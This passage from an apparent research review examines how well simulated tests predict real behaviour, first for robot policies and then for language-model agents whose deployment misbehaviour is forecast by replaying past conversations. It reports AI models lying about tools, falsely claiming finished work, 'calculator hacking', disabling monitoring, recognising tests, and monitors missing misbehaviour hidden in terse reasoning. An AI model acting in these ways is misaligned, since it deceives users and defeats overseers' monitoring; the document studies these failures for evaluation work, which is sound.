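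Reducing a simulator's compute can also change the result. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some video models reversed the real-world ranking of two policies when they generated images in 2 steps instead of 10. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, found a milder bias. Simulated and real scores rose together on all four tasks, but the simulated scores were slightly too high on three.

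### Few policies and few real trials

Most of these correlations were calculated from three to nine policies. With three, a simulator that ordered them at random would rank them perfectly one time in six. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval doesn't work for three policies. For a correlation of 0.911 over five policies, it gives an interval of 0.15 to 0.99. Averaging over several tasks helps, but less than adding policies, because the same few policies appear in every task.

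Some researchers get more data points by counting each combination of policy and task as one. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlations over 16 such combinations, but calculates MMRV separately for each task. This matters because a pooled correlation can be high just because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose two policies have real success rates of 90% and 80% on an easy task, and 30% and 20% on a hard one. A simulator that gives them 80% and 90% on the easy task, and 20% and 30% on the hard one, ranks them wrongly on both tasks, but the pooled correlation is still 0.95.

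*X2Real* (2026) uses only one policy and reports correlations between simulated and real results across tasks of 0.74 for success and 0.84 for partial progress. These correlations show that the tasks that are harder for that policy in simulation tend to be harder for it in the real world too. They can't show whether the better of two policies in simulation would also be better in the real world.

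Scores from real robots are uncertain too. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a repair to RoboTwin, a simulator that mishandled contact between objects. Before the repair, RoboTwin ranked the model HyVLA first of five, but HyVLA came fourth on the real robot. The repair raised the rank correlation from 0.40 to 0.97, and the published counts imply that the MMRV fell from 0.08 to under 0.01. But each model had only 30 real trials, and the top four succeeded in 24, 23, 21 and 20 of them. The difference between 24 and 20 successes is 13 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 22 points either way. Repeating the trials could easily have changed the real order, so the repair may have improved the simulator by less or more than the correlations suggest.

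*MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated results for picking up objects with 752 real trials and found a correlation of 0.96. For opening and closing things, with fewer real trials available, the correlations were positive but much less certain.

A high correlation may also be weak evidence of realism. Jeon and colleagues used an image editor to turn real scenes into spacecraft interiors, mine tunnels and disaster sites, then ran the eight policies there. The scores still correlated at 0.970 with the original leaderboard. The researchers take this as a sign that their method could test robots for places where trials are impractical. But it also shows that the simulation didn't have to resemble the real test scenes to rank these policies. If some of the eight are much better than others, almost any reasonable test would show the difference.

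### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A simulator with a known bias can still help to estimate a real success rate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim, which applies a statistical technique known as prediction-powered inference. The tester runs one policy in a large number of simulated trials and a small number of paired trials, each with a real and a simulated version. In its simplest form, the estimate is

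estimated real score = average of the simulated trials + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

Suppose the policy succeeds in 70% of 2,000 simulated trials. In 100 paired trials, it succeeds 58 times on the real robot and 70 times in simulation, so the average difference (real minus simulated) is −0.12. The estimated real-world success rate is 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58.

The 100 real trials alone would also have given 58%. The correction is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise, and that depends on how often the two halves of a pair agree. For n paired trials and N other simulated trials, the variance of the estimate is

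(variance of the paired differences)/n + (variance of the simulated scores)/N

The second term is small when simulation is cheap. The first depends on the pairing:

| | Real run alone succeeds | Simulated run alone succeeds | Both agree | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real trials only | – | – | – | ±9.7 points |
| Close pairing | 2 | 14 | 84 | ±7.7 points |
| Weak pairing | 17 | 29 | 54 | ±13.2 points |

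With close pairing, the estimate is about as precise as one from 156 real trials. With weak pairing, the real and simulated runs agree no more often than by chance, and the correction adds noise, so the tester would do better to ignore the simulator. Both pairings have the same average difference of −0.12, so the size of a simulator's bias doesn't show whether the simulator is useful. Even with close pairing, unlimited simulated trials would narrow the margin only to ±7.5 points, because the uncertainty in the 100 differences would remain.

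When N is very large, the correction helps only if the paired differences vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores vary equally, their correlation has to exceed 0.5. This correlation is over trials of one policy, whereas the earlier ones were across different policies. A simulator can rank policies perfectly without predicting which trials a given policy will fail.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method with a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used 60 paired trials at a time and hundreds or thousands of extra simulated ones. To make pairs agree more often, they gave both trials in a pair the same random seed and averaged each simulated score over slightly different starting positions. In one experiment, the paired scores had a correlation of about 0.7, and the 90% interval for the real score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.160.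 In the two experiments where the method worked, it reduced the number of real trials needed for an equally narrow interval by 20% to 25%, or slightly more, compared with testing without simulation.

In a third experiment, it saved nothing. The policy scored 98% on the real robot, which left little variation to predict, and the correlation over pairs was −0.05. The variance of the differences was 0.029, about twice the 0.014 variance of the real scores. An agent that nearly always behaves well would cause the same problem.

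The correction also assumes that the paired trials and the extra simulated trials come from the same mix of conditions. In the second experiment, the average simulated score was 0.82 for the paired objects but 0.77 for the extra ones, which came from a library of digital models. If the extra objects really were harder, the correction would make the estimated real score too low. The paired differences can't reveal this because they cover only the paired objects.

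### What carries over to language-model agents

Paired runs are the robotics method that carries over most directly to agentic test environments. OpenAI used them when it had GPT-5.4 redo its own coding sessions with simulated tools. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) used them to test a language-model agent controlling a robot. Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, attempted matched tasks in simulation and on a real robot, with 30 attempts per task in each. It averaged 34.2 in simulation and 31.9 on the real robot. On open-ended scenarios, its score was almost a third lower on the real robot, at 6.0 compared with 8.7 in simulation.

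Paired simulated and real trials are still rare. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents that write code to control robots, reports that most results come from simulation alone, and recommends that researchers state how many paired real trials they ran, if any. The same advice would also suit tests of software agents. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) borrows the phrase "sim-to-real gap" for agents that use tools, but it measures how far the accuracy of 21 models falls when the researchers introduce 22 kinds of disturbance, such as timeouts. Because it compares one test with another, it shows which models are fragile, but not whether the disturbances are as common or as harmful in deployment.

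Rank violation also works for agentic tests when the outcome is common, such as task success, but rare misbehaviour needs a different scale. Suppose one model misbehaves in 2 of every 100,000 sessions and another in 40, and a test ranks them in the wrong order. The MMRV is 0.00038, which looks almost perfect, although the second model misbehaves twenty times as often as the first. Using the logarithms of the rates would make the violation reflect this ratio, but the tester would then need enough data to measure a rate above zero for every model.

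The correction also works better for common behaviour than for rare behaviour. If an agent misbehaves in one session in 1,000, a sample of 100 paired sessions has a 90% chance of containing no real case. The average difference is then minus the simulated rate in those pairs, so adding it to the overall simulated rate gives an estimate near zero, however accurate the simulation is. For frequent behaviour, such as overselling finished work, a few hundred paired sessions could be informative. Agents often act differently when they repeat a task, so the tester should average several simulated runs for each real session, as Badithela and colleagues did for their robot.

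Agent testers shouldn't adopt the robotics technique of training the policy briefly on the simulator before testing it. If they did, they would be testing a different model from the one the company plans to release. The extra training could also teach the model to recognise the test environment.

The largest difference between the two fields is that an agent may recognise a test and change its behaviour. A robot policy may do badly because simulated images look odd, or exploit a simulator fault such as sliding, and paired trials can measure the resulting error. The effect of recognising a test could differ between models, so a correction estimated on an older model might fail for a newer one that recognises more tests. The tester would need paired trials of the new model. A robotics lab can run a new policy on its own robot the day training finishes, but an unreleased agent has no deployment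 sessions to pair with. A limited first release could supply some, but it would expose the first users to any problems the test had missed.

Comparable models are also scarce. A company may have only a few earlier models with enough deployment data, and they may have run in different scaffolds and served different users. Their abilities may also be so far apart that even a poor test would rank them correctly, as the spacecraft scenes did for robot policies. Checking whether the test can distinguish two models of similar ability is harder but more useful, and it requires many real sessions of each.

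Real trials of agents can also do lasting harm. Kadian and colleagues ended any run with more than 40 collisions to protect the robot, and a person watched every trial. The robot could then drive back and start again. But nobody can withdraw a file that an agent has leaked, and a customer who has already seen the agent fail won't react the same way a second time. Testers can run real trials on work that is easy to undo, such as code changes that a person reviews before anyone uses them, but this leaves out the irreversible actions that safety testers most need to predict. For those actions, the only real-world record to compare with the simulation may be a deployment log of something that has already gone wrong.

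## Forecasting deployment behaviour by replaying real conversations

Before releasing a new model, a developer can take real conversations with the previous model, end each one after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation. The developer doesn't have to invent plausible requests, and can use the share of bad responses to forecast the share in deployment, then check the forecast after release.

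### From old conversations to a forecast

To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave in ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues used conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest. What remains is a conversation prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next response to each prefix, in a set-up as close as possible to the real product.
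3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. Write and freeze a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of responses that the grading model flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The random draw distinguishes this method from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which contain far more troublesome conversations than normal traffic does.

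The study used 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and roughly 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. GPT-5 graded only the last response in each conversation.

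Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The final forecasts were therefore blind, but the team made them after the launch. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are weaker evidence because the team made them retrospectively.

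### Symmetric multiplicative error

Most of these behaviours are rare, so what matters is how many times too high or too low a forecast is. Williams and colleagues measure this with the symmetric multiplicative error:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

A perfect forecast has an error of 1. Forecasting twice the actual rate and forecasting half of it both give an error of 2.

The largest error for GPT-5.4, the 21-fold one mentioned earlier, was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The error is the ratio of the actual rate, 35.2 cases per 100,000 responses, to the forecast of 1.7. For fabricated facts, the forecast was 127.2 and the actual rate was 322.3, so the error was only 2.5-fold, even though the difference between the two rates was almost six times as large as for calculator hacking.

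The ratio would be infinite if a sample contained no cases, so the researchers estimate the rate from K cases in N responses as (K + ½)/(N + 1). This turns zero cases in 200,000 responses into 0.25 per 100,000. Small counts also vary a lot by chance, so a twofold or threefold error doesn't necessarily mean that the simulation is faulty. A behaviour that should appear three times in a sample could easily appear once or six times.

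OpenAI reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. For an actual rate of 10 per 100,000, an error of this size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.67 per 100,000.

### Does it beat assuming that nothing changes?

Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with actual rates for 20 categories in each of three releases. On a logarithmic scale, the 60 pairs had a correlation of 0.91. Much of this agreement arises because some behaviours are common in every model and others are rare in all of them. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88, and using GPT-5.2's actual rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4 gives about 0.87.

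The researchers had predicted in advance that simulation would beat this assumption of no change, and the results didn't support them. These four categories show how mixed the results were (rates are per 100,000 responses):

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
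| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 3.2 |

For the formal test, the researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of cases. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Common behaviours affect this average most, and simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded. An earlier version of the analysis gave simulation a slightly better average, though not significantly so, because someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

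Simulation's forecast had a smaller error than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. However, this split favours simulation in the first group and the no-change assumption in the second, because the error of assuming no change equals the size of the change, which is at least 1.5 in the first group and below 1.5 in the second. A developer also can't know before release which group a behaviour will fall into.

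Predicting the direction of a change is a fairer test, because assuming no change doesn't predict a direction. Across the three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%). Three of the six failures of Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the prompts, so the method couldn't predict any change. On the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, which brings their totals to 20 and 16 out of 27.

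A developer could therefore use simulation to warn of large changes, but the evidence doesn't support replacing the previous model's rates with simulated ones in every category.

### Errors from the environment and from old prefixes

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people ask the new model for different things. After GPT-5.4 was released, Williams and colleagues could separate these two sources of error by having it replay prefixes from its own traffic. This gave them three rates for each behaviour: GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's prefixes (the original forecast), GPT-5.4 on its own prefixes, and GPT-5.4 in deployment.

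Suppose these rates are 6, 12 and 9 per 100,000. The first two come from the same simulation but different prefixes, so the prefix error is 12/6 = 2. The last two involve the same kind of traffic, but only the second rate is simulated, so the environment error is 12/9 = 1.33. The full forecast error is 9/6 = 1.5, smaller than the prefix error, because the old prefixes made the rate too low and the simulation made it too high.

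In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software they used to run the model differed from the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since corrected this difference. Calculator hacking also requires a browser tool, so even a small difference in how the model receives that tool could change how often the behaviour occurs.

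A simulation can be unrealistic in ways that make a model less suspicious. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of simulated conversations as tests, close to its rate for real ones, but it mentioned being tested in its reasoning less often in simulation (0.007% of responses) than in deployment (0.018%). According to a comment under Williams and colleagues' forum post, these remarks tend to follow tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it. The comment implies that such surprises were rarer in the simulation. If so, the model made fewer of these remarks because the simulation lacked some of the faults found in deployment, not because it was more realistic.

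Developers can reduce the effect of a biased environment by simulating both the old and new models and comparing the results. OpenAI did this in its system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's safety tests. If the simulation halves the rate for both models, the ratio between them is still correct. The rates published for GPT-5.4 show that this correction sometimes works. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's actual rate of 56.0 by their ratio gives 54.4, much closer to the actual 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. But for non-violent wrongdoing, the same calculation gives 8.0, further from the actual 11.4 than the direct forecast of 12.0, evidently because the simulation's bias differed between the two models.

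Newer prefixes may reduce the other kind of error. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. They sampled from long periods to cover more kinds of use, but now think the latest traffic might have worked better. ChatGPT's system prompt also changed during the same periods, which makes this uncertain.

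### Replaying coding sessions

The forecasts so far concern ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI has also replayed its employees' Codex sessions with the tool simulator described earlier. In these studies, a monitor rates the severity of each response from 0 to 4. Level 3 means a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect the action and would strongly object to it, as when an agent disables a monitoring system.

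The simulation forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more level 3 actions than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's monitoring found an increase of similar size when employees began using the model. This is useful evidence that replay can forecast serious misbehaviour by agents, but the system card doesn't give matching forecast and observed rates, so readers can't calculate the forecast error.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each completed the final turn of the same 54,218 tasks. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's responses and 34 of Astra's at level 3, or 53% fewer for Astra. Because there were so few flags, the 95% interval for this reduction is wide, from about 30% to 69%, assuming the flags are independent.

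Astra's reasoning also showed evaluation awareness more often, in 9.6% of simulated sessions compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI points out that several models produced the original traffic, so the last figure isn't a clean comparison. When OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but suspicion that the models didn't voice might.

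Astra could also appear to improve on Sol if the monitor misses a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitor relies on the model's reasoning, and the system card reports that Astra's reasoning is often shorter and less likely to reveal misbehaviour. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe actions and 60% of Astra's, with no false alarms, the true counts would be about 81 and 57, a fall of 30% instead of 53%. OpenAI doesn't report the monitor's accuracy on these sessions.

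Checking the forecast after release doesn't reveal this kind of error. If a grader misses half of all cases both in simulation and in deployment, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 will match a measured rate of 10, although the true rate is 20. Only hand-labelled samples would expose the mistake. Preparing the data can also cause grading errors. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations had caused false alarms about fabricated facts, possibly more for one model than the other.

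### A test that outsiders can run

Outside researchers can't sample private ChatGPT conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response to 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat dataset, then compared the results with actual ChatGPT rates. The average error was 2.44, versus 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations.

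The companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), adds o3 and GPT-5 and covers 19 categories. In it, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the actual rate. An outsider could use such forecasts to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 responses from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not to detect a doubling in a behaviour's rate.

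Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models within each category, once by WildChat rate and once by actual rate. This removes agreement due to some behaviours always being more common than others. The average rank correlation was 0.57. With five models, a correlation of 0.6 means that 7 of the 10 pairs are in the right order, while guessing would get 5 right on average. WildChat rates therefore provide some information about which model behaves worse, but a single comparison could easily be wrong.

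The six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, which include lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, had forecast errors about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. A few extreme cases probably account for most of this difference, because 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of 11. WildChat has little agentic material to replay. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. The comparison also used ChatGPT traffic, which contains far fewer agentic conversations than Codex, so it doesn't show how well public chats would forecast the behaviour of coding agents.

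Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer can look the same whether or not the model had doubts.

These results may be better than an independent researcher would get. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with all the safeguards OpenAI uses in deployment, which a researcher working through a public interface might not be able to reproduce. They also had the actual rates to check their forecasts against, whereas a researcher who replayed WildChat with another company's model wouldn't know whether the typical error was 2 or 20.

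### Agreement with Petri's ranking

WildChat and Petri produced almost the same ranking of models, even though WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary requests and Petri's scenarios are designed to provoke serious misbehaviour over many turns. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each response contained anything misaligned, without being given a list of categories. For the 11 models that also appeared in a published chart of Petri scores, the rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order.

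Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the WildChat and Petri results. One is that models that behave well in ordinary conversations also tend to behave well when the stakes are high. WildChat would then be an easy way to gauge dangers that it doesn't contain. The other is that ordinary faults largely determine Petri's overall score. A model might lose points in an audit about sabotage because it invents facts or complies too readily, and the same faults would appear in WildChat. The agreement would then show only that both methods measure general quality. They don't know which explanation is right.

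The second explanation is simpler because it doesn't assume any link between everyday mistakes and rare, serious misbehaviour. A researcher could test it by splitting Petri's overall score into its dimensions. If WildChat rates matched the ranking for ordinary faults but not the ranking for sabotage or deception, ordinary faults would be the likely cause of the agreement.

Much of the agreement could also be due to release dates. Both methods show newer models generally behaving better, so simply ordering the models by age might match either ranking quite well. Comparing models released at about the same time would show whether the two methods agree beyond this trend.

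The comparison also has smaller problems. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some model names in the Petri chart from release dates. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias. Even a perfect match between WildChat and Petri wouldn't show that either one predicts how often a model misbehaves in deployment.

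### Long conversations, rare failures and new abilities

Deployment simulation replays only one response per conversation, so it can't show how the whole conversation would have gone with the new model. Suppose a user starts to suspect that strangers are following him, and the old model calms him down early on. His later messages then contain no delusion for the new model to reinforce, even though the new model might have encouraged his suspicion from the start. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in early experiments. But each extra turn needs a simulated user, so the experiments may have added new errors while removing old ones.

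Like any random sample, a replay can easily miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than once in 200,000 messages.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, and a filter marks 1% of conversations as risky, including all those that lead to the failure. The failure rate in the risky group is one in 100,000. Replaying a million risky conversations would produce about ten failures, and multiplying the observed rate by 0.01 would give the overall rate. The correction fails if conversations that lead to the failure look harmless, because the filter then misses them.

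The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar weakness. Williams and colleagues found no new kind in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, and concluded that none occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000. A behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in the sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. But this conclusion assumes that the search always finds a behaviour that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The only evidence from a real example is that a search of simulated GPT-5.1 responses would have found calculator hacking before release. That behaviour was common, so the example doesn't show that the search can find rare ones.

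A monitor may also flag odd behaviour but underrate its severity. OpenAI tested this for its GPT-5.5 system card by giving the monitor real coding sessions with severe misbehaviour, after removing the relevant category from its instructions. The monitor rated 95% of the sessions at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read sessions at levels 3 and 4, so they could have missed most cases of a new kind of misbehaviour.

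Old conversations also contain no requests that depend on abilities the old model lacked. If a new agent can manage a company's cloud accounts, people will start asking it to, but replaying old chats about cloud computing won't show how it handles the account password. Developers have to construct tests for such abilities until there is real use to replay.

Only the developer can run the most accurate version of the method, and its data cover only some users. Outsiders can at least compare forecasts with later results if the developer publishes both and keeps its methods fixed in between. But by the time OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it had changed the simulation so much that it judged a fair check of its GPT-5.5 forecasts infeasible.
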